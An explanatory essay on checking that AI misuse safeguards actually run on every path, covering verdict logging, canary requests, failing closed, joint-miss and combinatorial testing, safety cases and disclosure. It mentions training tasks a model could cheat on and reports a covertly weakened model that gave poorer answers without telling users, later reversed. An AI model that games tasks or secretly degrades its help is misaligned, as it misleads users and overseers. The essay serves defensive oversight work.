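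Anthropic did something like a full inventory of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models. In April 2026 it froze all changes to them for about a month. It wrote a specification that every environment had to meet, asked the owners to test and repair their environments, and required each repaired one to pass a new review before reuse. The review flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including misconfigurations, broken tasks and tasks that a model could cheat on. Training environments are not request paths, and nobody knows whether a similar review of request paths would find as many faults. Still, the result is some evidence of how much can go wrong in a large system that has grown quickly. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use.

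An inventory can't include a path that everyone has forgotten, but making unlisted connections fail is a partial remedy. Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, and automated reviewers check changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. Measures like these can stop an engineer from quietly connecting an unknown service to a model. They would probably not have stopped the contractor platforms, which were legitimate services with the wrong setting.

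### Evidence that a layer ran

An inventory records what should happen. Like annocheck's notes on compiler options, it can be complete and correct while a check does nothing.

Logging every verdict on every request, along with the layer and version that produced it, gives more direct evidence. Many logs omit some of this. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose classifiers examine every request and log the ones they block. If that log is empty, the classifiers may have found nothing harmful or may not have run. Logging a verdict for every request removes the ambiguity, because the number of verdicts should then equal the number of requests.

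Counting blocks is a poor substitute for counting verdicts, since the number of blocks can change for good reasons. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to stop fewer harmless requests. That change should not have affected the number of verdicts, but it would have set off an alarm designed to detect a sharp fall in blocks. An operator who then lowered the alarm's threshold would have made it less sensitive to a real failure.

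A verdict record can be small. If five layers each wrote 100 bytes for every exchange, a path as busy as Anthropic's contractor platforms (about 400,000 exchanges a day) would produce 200 megabytes a day. The record can leave out what anyone wrote, although a high score from a biology classifier is still sensitive if attached to a name. Daily totals for each path would be enough to reveal a missing layer.

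A developer needs the conversations, not just totals, to check whether the verdicts were right. The Frontier Model Forum calls logs a valuable and cost-effective way to find patterns that real-time systems miss and to learn about a classifier's blind spots, but warns that comprehensive logging raises serious privacy concerns. For customers who handle sensitive or classified information, it suggests that access controls may be more appropriate than detailed monitoring. Without detailed monitoring, a developer would know that a layer had run for those customers but could not check the conversations for its mistakes.

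A developer can also send a harmless request that should set off a known response. Antivirus companies have done this for decades with the EICAR test file, a short, harmless file that their products have agreed to treat as a virus. A user who saves the file and gets no warning knows that the protection isn't working. For an AI classifier, the developer would have to find a harmless phrase that the classifier always blocks, or train the classifier to block one, then send the phrase through each path as a customer or contractor would. The developer should also check that the block appears in the log. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one such request could have revealed both the missing block and the missing log entry on the first day.

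The test takes little effort, but it checks only the connection. A classifier that recognises one agreed phrase may still miss most harmful requests. The result also applies only to the account and settings that the tester used, and a fault can appear an hour later. If the test ran daily, someone would notice a fault affecting the tested account after about a day, compared with eleven months in Anthropic's case.

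Blocking every request that lacks a required verdict goes further, because it prevents the harm instead of reporting it afterwards. Engineers call this failing closed. It also makes failures easier to notice, since users complain when a product stops working. However, it causes more outages. If a request needs verdicts from five safeguards, each unavailable 0.1% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the product would be down about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, compared with 9 hours if it needed only one safeguard.

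Safeguards also delay the answer, because the user can't receive it until the slowest one has finished. A probe adds minimal delay. The Forum notes that language models prompted to act as classifiers take longer and need more computing, and that smaller ones cost less to run but may be less accurate. Developers can reduce the delay by running safeguards at the same time or by releasing the answer in pieces as the checks finish.

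Failing closed also depends on the inventory, because the software that blocks requests needs a list of the verdicts it should receive. If the setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms had turned off the classifiers but not the requirement for a verdict, the platforms would have stopped working at once, whereas if it had turned off both, they would have kept running without the classifiers.

The Forum's report recommends neither sending test requests nor blocking requests when a verdict is missing. Both are ordinary practice in other software, but their cost at the scale of a large AI product is harder to estimate than the arithmetic above suggests.

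### Running every layer on the same cases

To measure joint misses, a tester gives the same harmful cases to every layer and records every verdict, even after one layer has blocked a case. Products normally stop at the first block, which saves computation but leaves no record of what the remaining layers would have done.

Suppose layer A examines 1,000 harmful requests and misses 100. Layer B receives only those 100 and misses 50, so the stack lets through 5%. This result doesn't reveal how many of the other 900 B would have missed. If B would have missed 50 of them, the correlation between the layers' misses is 0.44, and a path without A would let through 10% of harmful requests. If B would have missed 450, the layers fail independently, and a path without A would let through 50%.

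A single run that records every layer's verdict gives the joint miss rate for any combination of layers, and therefore for every path in the inventory. Five layers, for example, have 31 possible combinations, and none needs a separate test. Yang used records of this kind to compare pairs of agent gates and calculate how many independent layers each pair was equivalent to.

The calculation works only if no layer changes what another receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed's refusal-priming prompt altered the model's answers, so anyone testing a stack with such a prompt also has to run it as deployed. An output classifier needs an answer to score, so the model has to answer requests that an earlier layer would have blocked. Because the safeguards then record without acting, the test requires the same containment as any other test with safeguards off.

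When the joint miss rate is low, the number of cases limits what a test can show. The calculation is the same as for a single classifier that catches every test case. If 129 harmful cases produce no joint misses, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the stack lets through less than 2.3% of such cases. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes 299 cases without a joint miss.

These figures assume that the cases are independent draws from the requests that matter. If the 129 cases were rewordings of just 13 requests, and every version of a request fared the same, the test would count as only 13 cases and the limit would be about 21%. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using generative models to make test cases more diverse. That may help, but a model can also produce hundreds of cases that differ only in wording.

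Some safeguards are awkward to include in a joint test. If the developer keeps banning testers' accounts, for example, the testers spend their time opening new ones instead of looking for weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that evaluating all safeguards at once is often impractical, and suggests testing some parts separately and combining the results.

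In the method Clymer and colleagues propose, the main group of testers works without bans but is told when a ban would have happened. A separate group measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks, and the developer adds that time to a tester's result for each ban. If a new account takes two days and a tester would have been banned five times, the developer adds ten days. The method thus estimates the delay caused by bans, a layer that the outside tests of OpenAI's safeguards had to leave out. It still assumes that the bans would have happened, which depends on the monitoring system running for that account.

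### Choosing which paths to test

Showing that a working stack rarely fails takes thousands of cases, but a layer that is switched off misses everything, so one good test request may be enough to find it. A developer looking for coverage gaps should therefore spread a few tests over many paths. The number of paths makes this difficult. Four attributes with three possible values each already make 3⁴, or 81, combinations, and a real product has many more.

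Combinatorial testing, which researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed for ordinary software, reduces that number. It relies on the observation that most software faults depend on one setting or on a few settings together. Instead of testing every combination, the tester chooses a small set of tests that includes every pair of values at least once. For the 81 combinations, nine tests are enough:

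| Test | Product | Account | Data retention | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat app | Ordinary | Standard | None |
| 2 | Chat app | Exempt | Short | Code |
| 3 | Chat app | Contractor | None | Web search |
| 4 | Coding tool | Ordinary | Short | Web search |
| 5 | Coding tool | Exempt | None | None |
| 6 | Coding tool | Contractor | Standard | Code |
| 7 | Direct access | Ordinary | None | Code |
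| 8 | Direct access | Exempt | Standard | Web search |
| 9 | Direct access | Contractor | Short | None |

Any two values from different columns appear together in exactly one row. If the classifier is off for all contractors, tests 3, 6 and 9 will reveal it. If it is off only when contractors use the coding tool, test 6 will.

The nine tests can miss a gap that needs three values at once. Suppose the classifier fails only when a contractor uses the chat app with standard data retention. Test 3 is the only one with a contractor in the chat app, and it uses no retention, so all nine tests pass. The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 ways to choose three values from different columns. Covering all 108 takes 27 tests, a third of the number needed to test every full combination.

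Some combinations, such as a contractor with access to the coding tool, may not exist in a real product. Leaving out test 6 for that reason would also remove the only test of the coding tool with standard retention, so the tester would have to cover that pair in another row.

The method's greatest weakness is that it covers only the columns and values somebody thought to list. If a tester had listed only ordinary and exempt accounts, the system would have passed every test while Anthropic's contractors had no classifiers. Combinatorial testing is a good way to use an inventory but can't replace one. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't mention combinatorial testing. The part of its report on testing controls "in combination" is about running several safeguards together, not choosing the products, accounts and settings to test.

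### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries use a safety case to argue that a product is safe enough to release, since test results alone don't establish this. A safety case is a structured set of claims, each with its evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In one, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of giving dangerous help, and in the other, that safeguards prevent it from doing so. The first argument covers every path to the model. Once a developer can no longer make it, every path needs safeguards, including those that nobody had a reason to protect before.

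Clymer and colleagues work through a case of the second kind, for an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Testers first measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many people would give up. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the expected damage if one succeeds, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to try. The expected damage is

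risk = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards lower the risk by making each stage take longer. If someone makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get past the safeguards for r requests, then

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

For example, a person who makes 10 requests a day needs 30 days to make 300. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, that person has the same chance of success after 90 days as they would after 30 days without safeguards. Anyone who gives up before day 90 has a lower chance.

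On a path where the safeguards don't run, E(r) is zero, and the risk from people who use it is the same as if the developer had no safeguards. Testers who work only on a protected path would still measure 60 days. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the released ones. As evidence, Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer says that the two differ only in how often it patches weaknesses. To know this, a real developer would need evidence that the safeguards had run on every path.

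Another claim is that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence for this is the developer's own commitments and the judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This part of the argument would not have covered Anthropic's contractor gap, because an internal setting turned the classifiers off without any attack.

The case also depends on a fast response. The developer promises to correct the product within a month of identifying a growing risk. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and with their example numbers it took three months for the risk to cross the limit. A month would then be soon enough. But the month starts when the developer notices, and Anthropic took eleven months to notice its gap. (The comparison is loose, because a public jailbreak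 would be available to everyone and the gap was open only to people on certain platforms.)

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They assume that an attacker needs at least two weeks and many requests, and leave faster kinds of harm as an open problem. Developers can allow for uncertainty with pessimistic estimates, but too much pessimism would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. For coverage, the structure is more useful than the number because someone has to write down the claim that the tested safeguards match the deployed ones, and a reviewer can then ask for the evidence.

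### How much to publish

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers show their reasoning to outside reviewers and sees value in publishing redacted versions. Deciding how much to redact is difficult, and in June 2026 Anthropic had to reverse such a decision within days.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a safeguard that made the model less helpful with building advanced AI systems, including the infrastructure for training them. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user", according to the system card quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic would alter the prompt or adjust the model itself so that Fable 5 gave a weaker answer instead of refusing or passing the request to another model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about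 0.03% of traffic.

The system card had disclosed that the safeguard existed, but users were not told when it acted, which was enough to undermine trust in other answers. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026), a software developer, pointed out that a user who got bad advice could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Researchers who test models would have had the same difficulty. Yang could find substituted judges because the logs showed which model answered, but a weakened Fable 5 would presumably still have been logged as Fable 5.

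Anthropic soon apologised and made the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic said that making them robust takes time, whereas it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and programmers would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as a result.

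The argument about probing has merit, because an attacker who gets a notice after every failed attempt learns something from each one. But Anthropic already used visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, where the possible harm is greater, so it evidently did not think secrecy was essential there. Invisible safeguards also make false positives hard to count, because people can't report a restriction they don't know about.

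Seeing which requests are blocked does little to reveal coverage gaps, because a user who gets an ordinary answer can't tell whether a classifier judged the request harmless or never examined it. To check, an outsider would need to know which safeguards the developer requires on each path a request can take, and perhaps how often they run.

Publishing such a map could help attackers. Anthropic's contractor gap probably did little harm because hardly anyone could have known about it, but a public map would have revealed it. Attackers could use even a map with no mistakes to find which exempt accounts were worth stealing.

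Secrecy also harms other developers, who may have the same fault and no reason to look for it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed its failures partly to prompt other companies to check for similar gaps, and that none of its rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. The account of the contractor gap was detailed enough for an engineer elsewhere to check whether any setting at their own company turns off both the blocking and the log. It gave attackers little help because Anthropic had already closed the gap.

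Companies may also redact more than they need to. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft left out anything important. The model objected that the company had removed a whole incident when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair but published the report without the incident. A review by a company's own model can't replace an outside review, but this example shows that there are options between publishing every detail and omitting an incident entirely.

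A developer can publish the safeguards it requires for each broad type of product and account, give outside assessors the full map, and describe each gap after closing it, including how long it lasted. If it publishes a map, it should test its safeguards against people who have read that map. Clymer and colleagues make the same point about any public description of safeguards. They argue that if testers lack information that attackers will have, their results will make the safeguards look stronger than they are.
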